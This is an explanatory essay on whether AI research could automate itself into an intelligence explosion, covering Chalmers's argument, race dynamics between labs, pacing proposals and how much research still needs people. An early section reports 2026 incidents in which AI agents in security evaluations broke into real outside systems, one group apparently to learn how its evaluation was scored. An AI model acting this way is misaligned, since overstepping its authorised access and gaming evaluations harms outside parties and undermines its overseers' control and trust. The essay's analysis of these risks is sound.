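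Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also argue that complete self-improvement requires a system to have an adequate description of its own workings. They support this with Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in mathematical logic which implies that a program can be written to obtain and use its own source code. They find no evidence, however, that present language models have this kind of access to themselves. The requirement matters much less for a system that trains a successor than for one that rewrites itself, since people have built increasingly capable AI without a full description of the human brain or of the models they were replacing.

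### The incidents of 2026

AI agents have already taken serious actions that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026).

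These incidents support part of Omohundro's argument. The agents were working on tasks people had given them, and they treated barriers as problems to solve, much as he said the chess robot would. So "responsive agency" is not enough to keep a system within the limits its operators intended. Hundreds of agents also cooperated, which suggests that agents working in parallel don't automatically become rivals.

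The incidents were not self-improvement, however, because finding out how a test is scored can raise an agent's score without making the agent more capable. To show self-improvement, investigators would need evidence that a system had changed its own weights or harness, or the training of a successor, without being asked. The change would also have to raise its ability on other tasks and last after the current task ended. An agent that leaves itself a useful note for later sessions meets a weak version of this standard, so the size of the gain matters. For recursive self-improvement, investigators would also have to show that the changed system found improvements the original could not.

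### Improvement without a goal

A process can produce greater intelligence without anything in it aiming at intelligence, as biological evolution did. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and over more than three billion years this produced human beings. David Chalmers used this example in *The Singularity* to argue that AI is achievable. He reasoned that if an unthinking process could produce human-level intelligence, people should be able to do it too, because they can plan ahead.

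The evolution of human intelligence suggests that an intelligence explosion could happen without anyone planning it. This evidence is weaker than it appears because of an observer-selection effect, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if intelligent life evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone able to ask how hard it was would live on a planet where it had happened. Human existence therefore proves that evolution can produce intelligence but gives little evidence of how often it does. Shulman and Bostrom find somewhat better evidence in animals such as octopuses and crows, which developed complex behaviour separately from the human line. They also estimate that simulating all the nervous systems in evolutionary history would remain far out of reach even after another century of rapid growth in computing power.

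Undirected selection is also slow. Omohundro notes that evolution removes a weakness only when competitors are exploiting it, whereas a system that examines its own design can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Salib similarly expects much more improvement from deliberate research than from accident.

Computer experiments have reproduced an early step of the process. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 short programs made of random bytes. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran them as a single program that could overwrite parts of itself, and then split them apart. Although nobody wrote a self-copying program or rewarded copying, self-replicating programs appeared within 16,000 rounds in about 40 percent of runs and took over the soup. They appeared even when the researchers switched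 off random mutation, because the programs altered one another.

The result held in several programming languages but not all. In one very simple language, the researchers could write a replicator by hand, but none arose by itself, possibly because the shortest working one was too long to form by chance. In his later book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas argues that replicators become more complex largely by merging with one another, as the ancestors of complex cells did.

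Replication alone is still far from an intelligence explosion. A program that doubled its numbers every round would fill all 131,072 places in 17 rounds and then stop spreading, and the last copy would be no better at anything than the first. The mathematician John von Neumann drew this distinction in work on self-reproducing machines that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang quote. He argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build more complex ones, and that this process can become "explosive". The programs in the soup do become more complex for a time, but selection there rewards copying, and the ability to design a better program would give no further advantage to a short one that already copies itself reliably.

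## Could an explosion result from decisions that nobody makes as a whole?

People have ordinary reasons for improving AI, such as keeping up with a rival's new release or getting software to do a tedious job overnight. People acting on these reasons aren't deciding to start an intelligence explosion, but enough of their decisions might together cause one. Whether they would depends partly on what could interrupt them, which David Chalmers addresses in his 2010 version of Good's argument.

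### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of ability. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument defends one step at a time:

1. There will be AI. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The example of evolution supports this step too.
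2. If there is AI, there will be AI+. Developers will probably reach AI by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++. This step is Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three hold only "absent defeaters".

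Some ways of making an intelligent being are not extendible. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce a genius by improving the process. Emulating a brain has a similar limit, since a more accurate emulation is only more like the original brain. Developers can extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. They make today's leading models this way and extend the method with each new one, so the second step has better support now than in 2010.

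The third step depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption and accepts that it could fail, for instance if the gains shrank with each generation. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind the argument are scientifically implausible. The dispute is about how hard further improvements are to find, which nobody can settle by making a decision.

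Chalmers counts some human decisions as defeaters, his term for anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war that destroys the necessary technology. Others are motivational, meaning that those who could take the next step don't want to. People might also decide that an explosion would be bad and prevent the research that could cause it.

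Chalmers counts only some obstacles to an explosion as defeaters. If each machine turned out only slightly better than the last and progress levelled off, his third premise would be false, but this would not count as a defeater. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote about a talk by Chalmers for the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. He took "absent defeaters" to cover anything that might get in the way. On that reading, the argument would be almost empty, because it would predict an explosion unless something prevented one.

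If the premises are true, an explosion will therefore happen unless there is a disaster, those who could take the next step don't want to, or somebody stops them. The AIs themselves could be reluctant. Salib argues that an AI has reason not to build a successor whose goals may differ from its own. But reluctance would have to be widespread to prevent an explosion. Suppose ten companies could each take the next step, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of declining. The chance that all ten decline is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Real companies influence one another, so a warning that persuades one to decline may persuade the rest, while a rival's product launch may make them more willing to proceed.

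There may also be no obvious moment to refuse to start an explosion. Chalmers notes that the process could in principle begin below human level, with any system good enough to design a better one, and suggests that programming ability might amplify itself. In 2010 it was unclear whether such systems would ever exist. A company whose AI already writes most of its code could pass the starting point without noticing.

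### Drexler's alternative

Drexler (2019) objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people who study superintelligence typically imagine a single mind pursuing a goal. Drexler instead expected "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks. AI research also consists of tasks, so services can take them over one by one. One service might generate training data while another looks for faults in code. Developers adopt whatever works and use it to build better services, including services that develop new services. The technology as a whole then improves recursively without any single system modifying itself.

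Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes a lasting role for people in this arrangement. Each research service would solve certain problems, and human researchers would still have to apply the answers and build something new. Somebody could in theory automate every part of AI research, but it "wouldn't be anybody's first choice". Drexler's report leaves more room for full automation, which it describes as incremental but potentially thorough. Services could take over the last human step as they had the first, by becoming good enough to do it.

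People direct every part of this process. They choose what each service is for, start it, decide whether its results are worth using, and can switch it off. But nobody has the job of deciding how fast the whole collection of services improves. As a small example, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several OpenAI teams stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because AI agents now handle much of that work. This was a sensible decision about people's time, but it also removed a human step from AI research, and the teams could make it without considering how fast AI ought to improve.

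So Drexler's process can be undirected in the accumulated sense even though every service in it has an owner. Each service is easier to reverse than a system that has started improving itself in secret, because its owner can see what it does and withdraw it. Reversing the whole process is harder, because a company's management could order its own teams to slow down, but nobody can give that order to all the companies at once.

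### Why each developer takes the next step

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to automate one more step of their research. Automating adds 3 units to a company's own payoff, because its next model arrives sooner and attracts more customers. It also subtracts 2 units from each company's payoff, because it increases the risk from systems that nobody has had time to check. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

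| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| A automates | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gains 1 by automating. If B automates, A loses 1 by automating too, but would lose 2 by holding back. So A does better by automating, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each company therefore loses 1, although both could have had 0 by holding back. Even though each makes the choice that is better for itself at every step, after ten steps each is 10 units worse off.

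This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices with a bad joint result. More generally, suppose there are n companies, automation gains the company that does it g, and each act of automation costs every company h. All of them automate and end up worse off when

h < g < nh

With h at 2, this happens to two companies if the gain is between 2 and 4, and to five companies if it is between 2 and 10, so more competitors make the problem more common. The formula also includes only harm to the companies. Most of the harm from an explosion that went badly would fall on everyone else, so a company could find automation worthwhile even when the total harm was enormous.

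The companies describe their own position similarly. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind. OpenAI also says, according to the same article, that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

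A developer may keep going for reasons other than greed. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley imagines a developer who thinks that AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well in its own hands and only 60 percent in a rival's. That developer would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. Two rivals can each believe this about themselves, and although at least one of them must be wrong, both have a reason to continue.

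Competition can also spread good practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". In his example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its safety standard is still far too low. Both effects are probably real. For the payoffs in the table to change, a better-funded safety team would have to be worth as much to a company as a faster model, and Amodei's example doesn't show that it is.

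### Automated research as an announced goal

However, the companies are pursuing automated research deliberately, and they announced it in advance. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes an October 2025 livestream in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these goals as the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme.

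OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company reached the first goal on time by its own measurements and is making strong progress towards the second. The "intern" carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn explains that the "researcher" could also set its own research questions and would need less supervision. Slate Star Codex described full automation as nobody's first choice in 2019, but OpenAI, one of the leading companies, has since set a date for something close to it.

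An automated researcher is not the same thing as an intelligence explosion. OpenAI wants one that works under human supervision, but says its reasons for building one do not mean it should necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. It also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the core challenge is to automate research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". His strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to build defences, an argument that every competitor can also use. Kahn calls it circular, because the answer to the dangers of powerful AI is then more powerful AI.

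If an explosion grew out of these plans, the companies would have foreseen the possibility without having chosen it. A factory owner who pours waste into a river to save money doesn't intend to kill fish, but knows the waste may kill them. OpenAI is in a similar position. It can't control what its competitors do, but it knows its own research could contribute to an explosion, and it can stop contributing.

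### Attempts to slow down

Some companies have begun to slow their own development. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. The company describes the wait as an experiment.

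The training delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the delay through its model of AI progress, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of 2 to 3 days later. The estimate is so low because research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still look for better algorithms, run experiments and refine existing models, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

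The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. The group predicts that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that even repeated waits have a limited effect because researchers keep using the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one.

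The exact numbers depend on one uncertain model, but data from OpenAI suggest the same conclusion. In August 2026, OpenAI moved its Astra model into higher-security environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

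Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company gives up by delaying. Archimedes, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up little by delaying.

Shared limits could avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In the two-company example, an agreement would work if a company that broke it lost more than 1 unit, because holding back would then be the better choice whatever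 the other company did. But Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Until somebody settles those points, a company that breaks the rules loses little beyond its reputation.

OpenAI's favoured measure, perplexity, also has problems. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit but consider others better, partly because developers could game this one. In their example, a developer trains a model to treat every word containing a Z as almost impossible. The model's score on ordinary text would get much worse, but it would remain nearly as useful, because even an extremely capable model need not use the letter Z. Perplexity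 also misses advances outside pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges, and this matters more for an explosion. AI could keep improving post-training methods and the software around a model while the developer stayed within the limit.

The Beijing statement's requirement of human approval has a different gap. It clearly forbids a system from improving itself in secret, but in the accumulated case people approve every step, so a group of companies could reach an explosion without crossing that red line.

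Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement would be similarly hard to ban by law, because the term covers many different activities. They range from using AI to write code that filters training data, which companies have done for years, to having a model build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks a company would be acting dangerously if it went that far, but banning only that extreme would still let developers approach it one step at a time. Amodei therefore proposes a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the period. It would apply to each major advance, so nobody would have to identify the step that turned ordinary automation into an explosion.

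Lifland supports waiting periods but would go much further, pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of powerful AI are great. They disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Lifland expects it to require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone could not last long enough. Amodei believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and puts less weight on an international agreement.

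Many people who work at frontier AI companies want somebody to be able to set the overall pace of AI development. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of these companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on technical and policy tools for controlling how fast automated AI development advances (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

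## How much of AI research still depends on people

A slowdown is easier to arrange while AI research still needs people, because people can stop working. Suppose the staff of a frontier AI company went home one Friday and left every agent running. By Monday the agents would have finished many of their tasks and produced more code and experimental results. It is much less clear that the company would have a better model a year later if nobody came back.

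In 2025, most employees at Anthropic said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. Since then, agents have quickly taken over much of the engineering, but people still make most of the choices and judgments.

### What people still supply

People contribute most to choosing problems. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by stage of research. High-level planning made up a tiny share of that output in August 2026, although agents were doing more of every kind of work than in January. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a similar division in about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code. People made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

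These figures show what people delegate, which may be less than AI could do. Anthropic tested ability more directly by selecting 129 moments when one of its researchers was about to make a poor choice. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. Claude Mythos Preview's proposal was judged better 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the company's best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. A model like that is useful for a second opinion but isn't ready to make these decisions in place of researchers.

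People spend more time judging results as agents produce more of them. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so Claude now also reviews every proposed change. By the company's estimate, this would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A false research finding can go unnoticed for much longer than faulty code, which tends to crash sooner or later.

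People also allocate computing power. At OpenAI they decide which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A mistake can waste weeks of chip time on a large training run. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing how much computing power a company gives to experiments designed by AI and to experiments designed by people. The ratio would show how far managers trust AI to choose experiments. The report describes a July 2025 workshop for AI company staff, academics and forecasters at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

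AI can supply more and more of its own training data, at least for AI research. One workshop participant from a frontier company used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Other fields may still need people to collect real-world data, so AI that improves itself without people might get better at AI research much faster than at medicine or manufacturing.

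Building chips, power supplies and data centres still requires people at nearly every stage, and Anthropic names chip production and grid expansion as possible limits on progress. The need for construction workers limits how much the loop could grow, but without them the agents could keep running on the installed chips until equipment failed or the electricity bill went unpaid.

### What the companies' figures count

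The broadest estimate of delegation comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may share blind spots with Claude.

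If the raters applied the same standard in both months, the rise is more informative than the 26 percent. But even 90 percent would not show that the loop could run without people, because a project with ten necessary steps would still need a person if Claude could lead only nine of them.

Outsiders can't easily check such estimates. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, but confidentiality may limit what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

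Claude's share of the code is easier to measure. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into production in May 2026, counting only lines that Anthropic can attribute to it. This figure is conservative because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) takes the September share from a securities filing. According to the same filing, engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

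That figure does not imply 45 times as much research. One quarter earlier, Anthropic had put the increase at 8 times and said even that almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) adds that coding is only part of a researcher's job.

OpenAI measures how long its agents run, and in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of running time, added up over agents that may work simultaneously. Five agents running for five hours each would slightly exceed that total, and an agent that spent its five hours on a dead end would count as much as one that succeeded.

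The agents also needed a lot of steering. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, with an AI classifier judging which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown considerably too, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become more important limits as agents speed up the rest of the work.

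### An experiment with research papers

Company figures describe people and agents working together, so they can't show what would happen without the people. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Salvaggio based his doubts about AI judgement on their experiment.

The team gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was whether changing a language model's weights could control its personality traits. The other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables of data had become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, further credit for running experiments on rented chips, and full access to the web. Researchers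 who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

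The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personality paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested the hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too quickly. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. It concluded from a few failed methods that no method of that kind could work, which the paper's reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

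The agents also managed their resources badly. One spent just over a third of its model credit and the other about 40 percent. One declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after an AI reviewer had rejected its paper again. When the team repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used up its credit in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had little to spend on testing its best idea or writing it up.

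Kirgis and colleagues give several reasons for caution. They studied only two questions. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed. Some members of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These problems could have lowered the scores by a point or two, but they probably don't explain why the scores were so low, since AI reviewers also rejected the papers and raised many of the same objections.

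A more serious limitation is that nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on this kind of research. A company might make most of its progress through small improvements to things it can already measure, in which case an agent that can't write a good conference paper could still do most of what the loop requires.

The models are also out of date. The team couldn't test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, and since the paper appeared in August, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has released several Gemini 4 models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent.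 Although freelance projects are not research, many also lack a simple automatic test of success, so newer models might well do better if the experiment were repeated.

### Why automatic checking matters

Agents have completed much longer tasks with very little supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days, supervised by one researcher. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff finished in 24 days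 and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

These projects show that agents can divide a huge task and keep making progress for weeks. They are weaker evidence that agents can choose a direction, because mathematicians had already proved both theorems and the agents had to put known arguments into a form a computer could check.

AI has also produced new mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So the agents of late 2026 can produce original ideas, but people chose the problems, and mathematics has an unusually clear standard for whether an answer is right.

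A reliable check makes even a low success rate useful. Suppose an agent succeeds in one attempt in ten, and a program can tell every success from every failure. If the agent makes 50 independent attempts, it has a better than 99 percent chance of ending up with a correct result, and nobody has to read the other attempts.

Suppose the only judge is an AI reviewer that accepts 90 percent of good results and 20 percent of bad ones. If 100 out of 1,000 attempts produce good results, it accepts 90 good results and 180 bad ones, so only a third of the accepted results are good. If each round of research builds on one accepted result from the round before, the chance that three rounds in a row rest on good results is about 4 percent. More computing power produces more attempts, but it doesn't increase the share of accepted results that are good.

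In the research-paper experiment, the AI reviewers rejected nearly every draft, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The reviews listed the most serious flaws alongside many trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Because both final papers were bad, nobody could tell whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected anything.

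AI research has some good automatic checks, such as whether a program runs faster or a model predicts text better. Developers can use these to guide agents and to train better ones. AI research has no such check for whether a question is worth asking or whether an improvement in a small experiment will also appear in a large model. This affects how much weight to give METR's evidence for faster progress at Anthropic, because much of it comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

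### Do people still define every search?

A sceptic could accept these achievements but argue that people still define the range of possible answers and decide what counts as success. On this view, an agent is only a very good search tool, and the loop would stop once people ran out of searches to set up.

AI agents can now propose possible answers to some research questions without people supplying them. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. It scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents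 proposed the hypotheses without a list of methods to choose from, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

The claim about success is better supported. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for that experiment, and the winning approach did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. The score, though a good measure of the task, was a less reliable measure of what the company wanted. People also supplied the question and the standard for a good answer in the research-paper experiment.

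People are also giving up some of their role in setting goals. A practice environment for training a model normally includes a task and a way to score it. When AI tools write a thousand of these environments, they also decide how to measure success in each one, even if a person chose the overall purpose. By late 2026, people usually set the overall goal and the final standard, while AI can often choose the methods and sometimes the intermediate goals.

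Anthropic argues that progress could keep compounding even if AI never learned to choose problems well, because each researcher could direct far more work. That may be right, but it describes faster research that people still direct. For progress to keep compounding without them, AI agents would also have to notice when the overall goal needed to change.

### Why experts read the same evidence differently

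The experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about what such evidence implies, partly because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. Toner and colleagues describe four:

| Model | What happens as AI takes over more research | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next, and remaining obstacles soon fall | Less and less |
| Fizzle | Automation spreads, but the extra research brings too little improvement to sustain the acceleration | Less, while AI's abilities level off |
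| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else | The tasks that AI cannot do |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do | Move on to the new work |

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, work can speed up at most tenfold if a tenth of it still proceeds at human speed, even if AI does the rest instantly. In the expanding-pie model, progress may be very fast, but the tasks that make up the tenth people do keep changing.

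The same observation can fit several of these models. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI systems that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict quick improvement.

The rise in Claude-led work from under 1 percent to 26 percent can also be interpreted in different ways. Someone who expects an explosion could argue that it is the early part of a curve that will soon approach 100 percent. Someone who favours Amdahl's law could reply that Anthropic has automated the easiest quarter of the work, and that the pace so far shows only how soon the company will reach the harder tasks. The failed research papers might be early examples of those harder tasks, or they might show only the limits of last summer's models.

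Evidence from 2026 counts against the view that running experiments and fixing complicated infrastructure are lasting obstacles to automation, since agents now do both. It reveals much less about harder tasks. The workshop report ranks research tasks in levels, from engineering to conducting experiments, proposing ideas, and then strategy and leadership. It reports no known benchmarks for the top two levels and warns that clear evidence about them may appear only shortly before full automation.

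They suggest watching how quickly AI moves from one level to the next, and whether researchers keep finding new work that only people can do. The second would help distinguish the expanding-pie model from the explosion model, but only after some time. Standard tests may become less helpful in the meantime. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

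### Needing no direction and needing no people

AI research could continue without human direction long before it could continue without human labor. If AI agents chose the problems, judged the results and allocated the computing power, the research might still depend on hundreds of people every day, including engineers who approved changes they no longer had time to understand and technicians who replaced broken chips.

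A person could still direct AI research even if AI did all of the work. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's research institute, describes an AI that a person could tell to make a better version of itself, and which would then do so "completely autonomously".

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A company could keep that oversight even after its research no longer required human labour, by making agents wait for people to review their plans and results.

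If a company doesn't deliberately keep people in charge, AI research's need for human labour may offer little protection against an intelligence explosion that nobody directs. For example, an electricity supplier can keep a data centre running without knowing what the AI agents inside it are working on.

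## When feedback between AI and AI research becomes an explosion

If AI agents took over all the research at a frontier AI company, progress would accelerate only if the agents' capacity for research grew faster than the research got harder. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement leaves harder ones for the next round.

Economists who study innovation have an equation for this balance, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply to AI in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Clark of Anthropic. The group concludes that the existing evidence is preliminary and mixed, but consistent with an explosion driven by software alone.

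### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of AI software. In practice A usually measures efficiency, so when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much. The equation is

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

- dA/dt is the rate at which the software improves.
- E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, adjusted for how fast and how good they are.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. With λ at 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ below 1 the gain is smaller, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
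- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage improvement that the same researchers achieve in a month.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

While people do all the research, E depends on hiring. After full automation, E consists of AI agents, and if the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. E is then proportional to A, or E = kA. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

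(dA/dt) / A = C · A^(λ−β)

where C combines the two constants. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Growth therefore accelerates only when

r = λ/β > 1

The number r, which economists call the returns to research effort, is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An r of 1.2 means that doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. If r is 1, growth stays at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

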